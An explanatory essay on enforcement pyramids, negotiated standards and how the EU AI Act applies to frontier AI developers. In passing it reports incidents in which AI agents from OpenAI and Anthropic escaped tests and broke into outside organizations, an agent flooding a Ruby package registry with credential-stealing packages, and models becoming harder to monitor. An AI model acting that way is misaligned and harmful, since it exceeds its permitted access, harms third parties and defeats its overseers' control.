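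Starting at the base of the pyramid saves money, because persuasion costs less than litigation and is enough for many firms. It also avoids antagonizing managers who would have complied willingly. Kagan and Scholz found it difficult to tell a calculating firm from an objector or a bungler. The pyramid eases this problem because officials don't have to know a firm's motive in advance, and the firm's response to advice gives some evidence of it. A bungler repairs the fault when someone points it out, while a calculator stalls and is sanctioned.

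Ayres and Braithwaite's most distinctive claim is that persuasion at the base works because of the severe sanction at the top. Suppose a company would save $10 million by ignoring a warning, and the next response is a $2 million fine. The fine alone will not make the company comply. But if the agency can then impose a suspension that would cost the company $200 million, the company should heed the warning as long as it thinks the chance of suspension is above 4 percent. Officials can then be polite, because the company knows what they could do. Ayres and Braithwaite inferred that an agency with stronger sanctions would use them less often.

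A severe sanction cannot work alone. If an agency's only sanction is to close a company, politicians and judges will not let it do so over a missed test, and the company knows it. Milder sanctions give the agency a proportionate response, and each refusal by the company makes the next level easier to justify in public. California and New York have little of this structure for frontier developers. Their main sanction is a small civil penalty, so regulators there have no severe sanction to back up persuasion.

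### Tests of escalation

The theory is hard to test because the most severe sanctions will be rare in an agency's records if the theory is right, but also if the agency is afraid to use them. Researchers have mostly tested parts of the theory.

The best evidence on escalation itself comes from American air pollution regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states classify plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators," which brings closer scrutiny and higher fines. This resembles the list of past offenders in Harrington's model. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used enforcement records to estimate a model of how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls. It found that both the fines and the classification itself burdened most plants. In its simulation, removing escalation while holding fines constant raised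 the damage from pollution by 164 percent. That result depends on plants looking ahead as the model assumes. The study also covers only the steps from scrutiny to fines, so it does not show whether starting with friendly advice adds anything.

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker came closer to testing the whole theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, some of which the country's competition and consumer regulator had investigated, to examine whether officials had matched their treatment to the firm's conduct and whether firms treated this way later complied better. They found limited signs that officials behaved as the theory recommends, and at most small improvements where they did. The firms reported on their own conduct, and a survey cannot easily show whether good treatment produced compliance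 or compliant firms received better treatment. Still, it is telling that they found so little of the theory in practice in Australia, Braithwaite's own country, where it had unusual influence.

The pyramid also gives officials wide discretion, which they could misuse. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the value of that discretion in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), an experiment on 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing plants it suspected. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

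To separate the effect of more visits from the effect of less discretion, the researchers estimated a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. When free to choose, the inspectors visited half the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. A visit the inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Discretion was useful here because the inspectors knew which plants were likely to be dirty. A new AI regulator would not yet have such knowledge and would need to gain it through early contact with the companies. The experiment also concerned discretion over whom to inspect, so it is weaker evidence on whether officials should be free to forgive the violations they find.

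Together, the studies support concentrating attention and penalties on firms with bad records. None compared agencies that differed only in their most severe sanction, so the claim that such a sanction makes persuasion work is based mostly on game theory and case studies.

### Firms that do not respond, and sanctions nobody uses

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) argues that the enforcement pyramid takes too narrow a view of why firms break rules. A company may do so because of its internal culture, pressure from competitors or confusion about what the rule requires, and a heavier sanction does not necessarily affect any of these. An official who escalates against a confused company will increase its costs without helping it understand the rule. Escalation can also damage the relationship so badly that it becomes difficult to return to persuasion, although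 the theory depends on officials being able to do so.

Defenders can reply that officials are supposed to learn a firm's motive from its first response, and that no agency has to escalate against a firm that is trying to comply. This reply works better for a confused company than for one under competitive pressure. A developer that skips tests only because its rivals do may ignore a regulator that escalates against it alone.

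Baldwin and Black also stressed that regulators have limited capacity. Each step up the pyramid takes staff, evidence and legal authority, and an agency that lacks them cannot credibly threaten to escalate. The EU AI Office has 40 safety officials among its 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Forty officials is a lot for a small number of frontier developers by the standards of factory inspection, but evaluating one frontier model takes far more expertise than checking a guard on a machine, and the companies can hire many more lawyers.

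The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte made a more political criticism in *Transcending the Deregulation Debate?* (2013), which examined British workplace safety. They documented a steep fall in inspections and prosecutions while officials and governments described their approach as responsive and risk-based. In their view, the theory made an agency's withdrawal from enforcement look respectable, because a regulator that always persuades can claim to be working at the base of the pyramid. Employers who never see anyone face the sanctions at the upper levels will stop expecting them. In the example of the $10 million saving, their estimate of the chance of suspension would drop below 4 percent, and the warning letter would no longer deter them.

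In *The Essence of Responsive Regulation* (2011), Braithwaite replies that a regulator must show that its ultimate sanction is formidable and that it will use that sanction when necessary, though only as a last resort. On this view, Tombs and Whyte described a failure to practice the theory. This is a fair reading of the theory, but Nielsen and Parker's results suggest that the failure is common. The theory needs officials to use an expensive and unpopular sanction now and then, so its defenders have to explain why the officials' superiors would allow it.

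Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) examines that problem in the Australian regulator's enforcement of cartel law. Businesses and some politicians did not see cartel conduct as morally serious, so severe enforcement brought political attacks on the regulator, while mild enforcement deterred nobody. Parker concluded that a regulator cannot escape this trap alone, because it needs political support for the view that the violation is wrong. Frontier AI regulators in Europe face similar political pressure from abroad. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* warns that formal cases against the two developers could escalate tensions with Washington.

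A pyramid of sanctions also works poorly when it lacks moderate penalties. The Gujarat regulator could order a polluting plant to close or have its electricity and water cut off, but the pollution statutes did not let it impose an ordinary fine. Such severe sanctions suit extreme violators but leave an agency with few options against a plant that is moderately over the limit. An AI regulator with the same gap would have to choose between sending a warning letter and removing a product that millions of people use at work. Legislators can fill the gap by authorizing daily fines, orders to repair a specific fault, or limits on particular uses of a model, provided they do so before the agency needs these powers.

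Gradual escalation is least suitable when the first violation could be a disaster. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, who extended the pyramid in *Smart Regulation* (1998), thought a graduated response inappropriate for risks of irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness, since the agency cooperates in the first round and only afterwards learns that the firm has cheated. If the cheating causes harm of this kind, retaliation comes too late to prevent it.

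Ayres and Braithwaite argued that officials should normally start with persuasion, but accepted that they may start higher on the pyramid when the danger is grave. A regulator can also begin escalating over earlier violations, such as a missed test or a weak containment system, so that it can pass through several levels before anyone is hurt. That seems the most promising way to apply the pyramid to frontier AI, but it requires officials to find out about missed tests inside a laboratory and to be willing to punish conduct that has not yet harmed anyone.

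### The sequence in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that resemble the pyramid. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and fines. Informal dialogue comes before all of these.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
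|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Discuss compliance and invite a company to share documents | Used with many providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Information request | Require documents and answers by a deadline | Used since August 2026 |
| Model evaluation | Require access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so | None reported |
| Corrective measures | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model | None reported |
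| Fine | Penalize a violation or a refusal to cooperate | None reported |

Article 91 governs the information requests and lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the company first. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how far an evaluation can go. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. To keep its tests confidential, it can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators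 did.

Article 93, which covers corrective measures, allows a return to negotiation at a high level of the pyramid. Before the European Commission orders a measure, the company can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the company gave it misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. This matches the theory's advice to de-escalate when a firm cooperates, while letting the Commission escalate again if the firm's cooperation was not sincere.

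Although the fine comes last in the table, exclusion from the European market could be the more severe sanction. If the developer in the earlier examples earned a fifth of its $50 billion turnover in Europe, a ban would cost it $10 billion a year in sales, compared with a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The Commission can also impose a fine earlier, because Article 101 allows it to fine a company that ignores an information request or refuses access to its model. A company therefore risks a fine if it stalls at an early stage in the hope that the Commission will lose interest.

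Officials also don't have to go through the levels in order. The implementing act lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a preliminary finding of a violation. This partly answers the objection that a first violation could be catastrophic, although the Commission still has to recognize the danger before the harm occurs. Ordinary cases will be slower, because a company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

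### From dialogue to the first formal requests

The Commission relied almost entirely on cooperation in the first year. When the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, its guidance, reproduced by EUbusiness, promised that the AI Office would work closely with providers for a year before its enforcement powers began, particularly with those that followed the Code of Practice. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, described this period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2, 2026).

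In the spring of 2026, the European Commission could use only persuasion to get access to AI models with strong hacking abilities. It had no stronger measures to escalate to, so it had to wait for each company to decide. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting as far as discussing access. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

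In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations during tests. They told the European Commission before the public. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official confirmed this and said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally." The Commission gained the powers to do so two days later, on August 2.

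The first formal requests went out in late August, though accounts differ on the day. Mätzler gives August 24 and quotes the document's title, which suggests he had seen one of the requests. An article by lawyers on Mondaq, a legal briefing site, gives August 29, and Mills gives September 1. The Commission may have sent the requests in batches, and the later dates may reflect when it announced them. Mätzler's date deserves the most weight because his work brings him closest to the recipients.

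Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. If that account is right, the second set is a clear case of responsive regulation, because the Commission used its formal power on companies that had ignored its informal efforts. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the 30 companies to questions about safety and security. It adds that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not establish a violation.

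The document's title, "Simple request for information," caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes a similar category in Article 75 of the AI Act, which covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Requests to model providers about their duties fall under Article 91, which has no voluntary category and requires the provider to supply the information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also said that answering would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe. A company that treated the request as optional would therefore have risked a fine.

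On October 9, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). By then, the voluntary phase with OpenAI and Anthropic had ended. Both companies had handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a press report that Constantin (2026) summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify.

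In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek, a French technology site, reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that each company had received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by November 24.

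In December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. About five months after the incidents, the Commission had moved up one level of its pyramid and was considering the next.

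Whether this pace is too slow depends on what the companies did in the meantime, which is unclear from the public record. The pace is consistent with responsive regulation, because each formal step followed an informal one that had produced too little. It is also what Tombs and Whyte would expect from an agency that prefers to keep talking. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that took the second view and urged the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories, including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. An evaluation would address this because officials would test a model instead of reading its developer's account of it.

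### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act applied to the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because the agents broke out during tests.

A Commission official gave the press a narrower reading of the exemption, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading has practical appeal, because the exemption presumably exists to let companies experiment in private, and an attack on somebody else's servers is not private. But the text ties the exemption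 to when a company places the model on the market, and a model that escapes has not obviously been placed on any market. Article 2(8) does withhold the exemption from testing "in real world conditions," but the Act defines that phrase in terms of deliberate trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing that happened before release could matter. Lawyers for the companies could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market,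 and that it then also covers risks that arose while the model was being built.

Each model's release date therefore matters. The exemption covers only testing before release, so a company cannot easily rely on it when testing a model it already sells. For a model that was never released, the Commission would need a broader reading of the rules, which it has signaled that it holds. Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48, and Stan reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release. These are the enforcing body's claims about the law, and no court has yet ruled on them.

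A fine would probably lead to such a ruling, since the companies could challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase fines. Until then, the doubt also affects the lower levels of the pyramid, because a developer that expects to win in court has less reason to agree when officials ask it to change how it tests its models. The developer may still prefer binding commitments to years of litigation. So may the Commission, which would risk losing all its authority over testing if the case went to court.

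## Negotiating an engineering standard under threat of a stricter law

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests they must run or how well they must protect a model's weights. Legislators brought general-purpose AI into the Act late and left these provisions underspecified, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The EU negotiated the engineering details with the developers and many others.

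Regulators negotiate technical standards because a company's engineers know which tests work and what each one costs. Methods also change faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can propose updates to a negotiated code as the technology develops, and must review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). But the engineers work for companies that would save money under a weak standard. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that developers also need an incentive to follow an agreed standard, preferably fines under a federal law, and that outsiders need evidence that they do.

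### The price of an agreement

Economists who study pollution have modeled why a company would agree to a costly standard that no law yet requires. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) attributes it to a background threat, meaning the prospect of a stricter law if negotiation fails. Suppose the law would cost a company L, and the company puts the chance that it passes at p. If the talks fail, the company expects to lose p × L on average, so it will accept an agreement that costs it A as long as

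A ≤ p × L.

If a mandatory rule would cost $200 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing, the company will accept any agreement that costs it up to $80 million. That limit would rise to $120 million if the chance were 60 percent, and fall to $10 million if it were 5 percent. The company uses its own estimate of that chance, so the regulator gains nothing from a threat that the company's lobbyists don't believe. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the 1997 version of the model, found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that the agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass.

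The regulator also has a minimum it should accept, which *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) derives in the same way. Suppose the $200 million rule would leave the public $300 million better off after costs. A 40 percent chance of that is worth $120 million, or $110 million after subtracting the $10 million the regulator would spend trying to get the bill passed. It should reject any agreement worth less than $110 million to the public. If the cheapest precautions do the most good, a $15 million program might be worth that much. The two sides could then settle anywhere between $15 million and $80 million, depending on their bargaining power. An agency whose minister needs a deal before an election will probably settle near $15 million.

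Companies can also lobby to weaken the threat. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the chance of a law as depending on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. If lobbying reduced the chance of the $200 million rule from 40 to 30 percent, it could save the company as much as $20 million in concessions.

A voluntary improvement can have the same effect. Suppose the company spends $20 million on precautions that already give the public half of what the law would achieve. Officials now have less to gain from the law and put less effort into it, so its chance of passing falls to, say, 20 percent. The company then faces a 20 percent chance of spending $200 million and an 80 percent chance of spending only the $20 million, which averages $56 million. The most it would concede falls from $80 million to $56 million. Fleckinger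 and Glachant conclude that such early self-regulation harms the public if the regulator would otherwise have negotiated an agreement, but helps if the regulator can only legislate. The harm disappears if officials can influence the law's strictness but not its chance of passing.

A threat against a whole industry lets companies leave the work to their rivals. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator will tax both unless they reduce their total from 20 units to 16. If both cut 2 units, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut 4 units and earns $84, while the other earns $100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with $64. Each firm would therefore rather cut alone than pay the tax, but it earns the most if the other cuts alone. One firm ends up making all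 the cuts, and the industry meets the target, but the cuts cost more in total than they would under the tax. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that cuts alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax needed to meet that target, so it no longer has a reason to cut alone.

### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises. The European Commission said it would consider legislation if the industry failed. EU governments had wanted 120 grams, so the carmakers had already negotiated a weaker target.

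The carmakers missed even the easier target, with an average of about 159 grams in 2007 and 154 in 2008. Their collective promise set no quota for any single company, so a maker of heavy cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down.

In 2009 the EU replaced the agreement with a regulation that set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer's limit depended on the weight of its cars. For every car it sold, a manufacturer over its limit owed €5 for the first excess gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each additional gram. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by four grams would owe €140 million. From 2019 the charge was €95 for every excess gram.

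Average emissions then fell to about 120 grams in 2015, well below the limit. The average fell by a little over 2 grams a year between 1995 and 2007, and by almost 5 grams a year over the next eight years. The charge may not explain all of the faster decline, because fuel prices also rose sharply in 2008, a recession pushed buyers toward smaller cars, and governments such as France's began to tax cars according to their emissions. The regulation also introduced the charge and gave every company its own duty at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which of the two mattered more.

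Much of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official test results with fuel use on the road and found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 percent for new cars in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015. Official emissions fell from about 170 to 120 grams over that period, or by 29 percent. Adjusted for the gap, they fell from about 185 to 170 grams, or by 8 percent. The charge depended on the test result, so it rewarded carmakers for good results whether or not their cars used less fuel. An AI developer whose fines depended on a fixed set of safety tests would have the same reason to prepare its models for those tests.

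### The grid standards after the 2003 blackout

North American electricity companies founded the organization now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC, in 1968, after a 1965 blackout. Through it they wrote voluntary standards for running the grid. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while the local utility's alarm software was out of order, and the failure spread until about 50 million people had lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies had violated several of these standards. Its first recommendation was that governments make the standards mandatory and punish violations.

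Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in 2005. The industry still drafts the standards and votes on them through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each one before it binds American companies. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. The first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

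No blackout on the scale of 2003 hit eastern North America in the following 15 years, but such events were also rare before the law. The previous one in the region was in 1965, 38 years earlier. If the risk had stayed at one in 38 years, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of going 15 years without one. Utilities also bought better monitoring equipment and trained their operators after 2003, partly because of the blackout. It is therefore unclear from this record whether the sanctions had a strong effect or almost none.

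Events in Texas give better evidence of what a sanction adds and of its limits. After a cold spell caused power cuts in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare for winter. NERC issued voluntary guidance, which FERC could not fine companies for ignoring. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down power plants across the state. Millions of people lost electricity, and more than 200 died. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August. Fines for breaking existing standards had not made the industry write a new one it didn't want. A regulator of AI developers would need a way to make the industry write standards as well as follow them, such as a deadline after which the regulator could impose its own text.

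### Whether negotiation prevents lawsuits

American agencies have also negotiated binding rules, so we can check whether negotiation reduces legal conflict. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings companies, public-interest groups and other affected parties together to draft a rule before publishing a proposal for comment. The lawyer Philip Harter, who promoted the idea in the early 1980s, expected it to save time and avoid litigation. Congress endorsed it in a 1990 statute.

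Cary Coglianese, a scholar of law and regulation, found in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that negotiation made rulemaking neither much faster nor less prone to lawsuits. The Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 for its ordinary rules. Opponents challenged half of the 12 completed negotiated rules in court, compared with 35 percent of the agency's significant rules overall.

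Coglianese's count does not show that negotiation provokes litigation, because it covers only twelve negotiated rules. If those rules had carried the usual 35 percent risk of a lawsuit, chance alone would have produced six or more lawsuits about one time in five. But if negotiation had reduced the risk to 10 percent, the probability of six or more would have been less than one in a thousand. The count is therefore good evidence against the large reduction that Harter had promised.

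Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese should not have counted rules on which the parties never agreed or from which the agency later departed, or treated minor lawsuits that ended in a settlement as failures. He calculated that negotiation saved considerably more time than Coglianese had found. Leaving out the failures is reasonable for judging what a successful agreement achieves, but an agency deciding whether to negotiate cannot know in advance whether the parties will agree.

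*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), by Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein, draws on interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six ordinary rules at the same agency. Those who had negotiated thought better of the final rule and reported learning more. This is weak evidence that the negotiated rules were better, since participants may have approved of a rule just because they had helped write it, and the agency had chosen which rules to negotiate. The learning matters more for frontier AI, where officials know much less than the companies. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably negotiate to learn what the engineers know, but should expect about as many lawsuits as before.

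### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the main negotiated standard for frontier developers. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society commented on the drafts over nine months.

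Model providers had more access than other groups. The European Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs at each stage of drafting, as well as to the plenary meetings open to everyone. *Regulating AI Agents* reports concerns, raised near the end of the process, that several leading American providers had disproportionate influence over the final text. Some of this inequality was deliberate, since the AI Act gives model providers the leading role and other groups a supporting one.

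The negotiators worked under the threat of Article 56 of the Act, which allowed the European Commission to impose its own common rules if the Code was not ready by August 2, 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The underlying duties would apply from that date with or without the Code. In terms of the bargaining model, the chance of a mandatory rule was already close to 100 percent, and the developers were bargaining over what it would require.

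The chairs published drafts of the Code in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The March draft gave developers more freedom in how they met the safety goals. It also dropped the key performance indicators, which would have measured their progress, and narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). Industry groups had pressed for less prescriptive rules. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by a technology trade association, objected that lawmakers had rejected mandatory external assessments when negotiating the Act, and that the draft Code specified the makeup of evaluation teams in too much detail.

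The final text of July 10, 2025, reduced the 16 safety and security commitments of the March draft to 10. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, describes this as consolidation, so the smaller number does not in itself mean weaker duties. The copyright chapter became stricter, with firm commitments replacing promises of "best efforts." The text also kept independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Losing the performance indicators probably hurt the regulator more, because without agreed measures officials and developers can argue over whether a company has done enough.

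### Who signed, and what a signature earns

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on August 1 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the lower number does not prove that several have, because the Commission warns that its list may be incomplete. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

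Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta has since joined a separate voluntary EU code on labeling AI-generated content, the Croatian magazine Bug reports in *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. Meta evidently judges each European code by what it requires rather than objecting to all of them.

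Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act, but not what the Act requires. The Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. It also promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every measure in place. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected smaller fines.

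The problem in Dawson and Segerson's example does not arise here, because the Act binds Meta whether or not OpenAI signs the Code. Each developer only has to compare the cost of following the Code with the cost of proving compliance on its own. Suppose following the Code costs $50 million a year, while a company's own measures cost $40 million and answering the AI Office's extra questions costs another $5 million. The company would refuse to sign. If the AI Office used its powers enough to raise the cost of the extra questions to $20 million, the company would sign. The Code therefore attracts more companies if the AI Office closely examines those that have not signed.

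The Code has also filled a gap in the Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents but defines them in terms of physical harm, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, and so seems to leave out most cyberattacks. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, as do the Commission's guidelines. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) finds this broader reading persuasive but notes that it binds neither companies nor courts. Even a company that has accepted the Code may interpret it narrowly if the text allows. OpenAI, a signatory, reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

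### The threat facing American developers

American developers have no comparable federal duties, so a negotiator in Washington would have to rely on the prospect of a future law. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, made such a law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so some of this concern is about electricity and land rather than the safety of models.

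Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need the support of four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Committee leaders are also competing for control of AI policy. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

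A bill must clear all of these obstacles, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a developer gives a safety bill an 80 percent chance of passing the House, then a 50 percent chance in the Senate, then a 40 percent chance of being signed or surviving a veto. The bill's overall chance is 16 percent, so to avoid a law that would cost it $200 million, the developer would accept a negotiated standard costing at most $32 million. But Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the developer also expects a 50 percent chance of a law under his successor should the first attempt fail, the overall chance rises to 58 percent and the most it would accept rises to $116 million, before any discount for the delay. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they suggest that a developer planning several years ahead has more reason to negotiate now than one considering only the present Congress.

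It is less clear whom the developers could negotiate with. In 1998 the carmakers made their promise to the European Commission, which alone could propose the law they feared. In the United States, the president can sign an accord with developers but cannot promise that Congress will not legislate, and no congressional leader can bind the next Congress. A developer that made a major concession to the White House might face the law anyway, so it will concede less to reach an agreement.

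Developers want a federal law to replace the differing state laws, so Congress can offer them one in exchange for a standard. The draft FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on model safety, may soon replace fewer of those laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, which would leave states free to go further, and she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, and states can pass laws without Congress. For the next two years, new state laws are probably the more credible threat, but the fines in existing ones are so small that copying them would add little to L.

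### Weak rules on the wrong company

A law's effect also depends on which companies it covers and how strict it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. Each company pays for its own improvements in safety and performance, and the two share the revenue, which rises as safety and performance improve. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

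In the paper's basic example, the two companies, a developer and a specialist, split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4, which the companies already exceed, but requires nothing of the developer. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. If the developer spends nothing on safety, its half of the revenue is worth 0.2. If it contributes its usual 0.25, it earns 0.25 from safety, less a cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875. So it stops investing in safety, the specialist does the minimum, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety.

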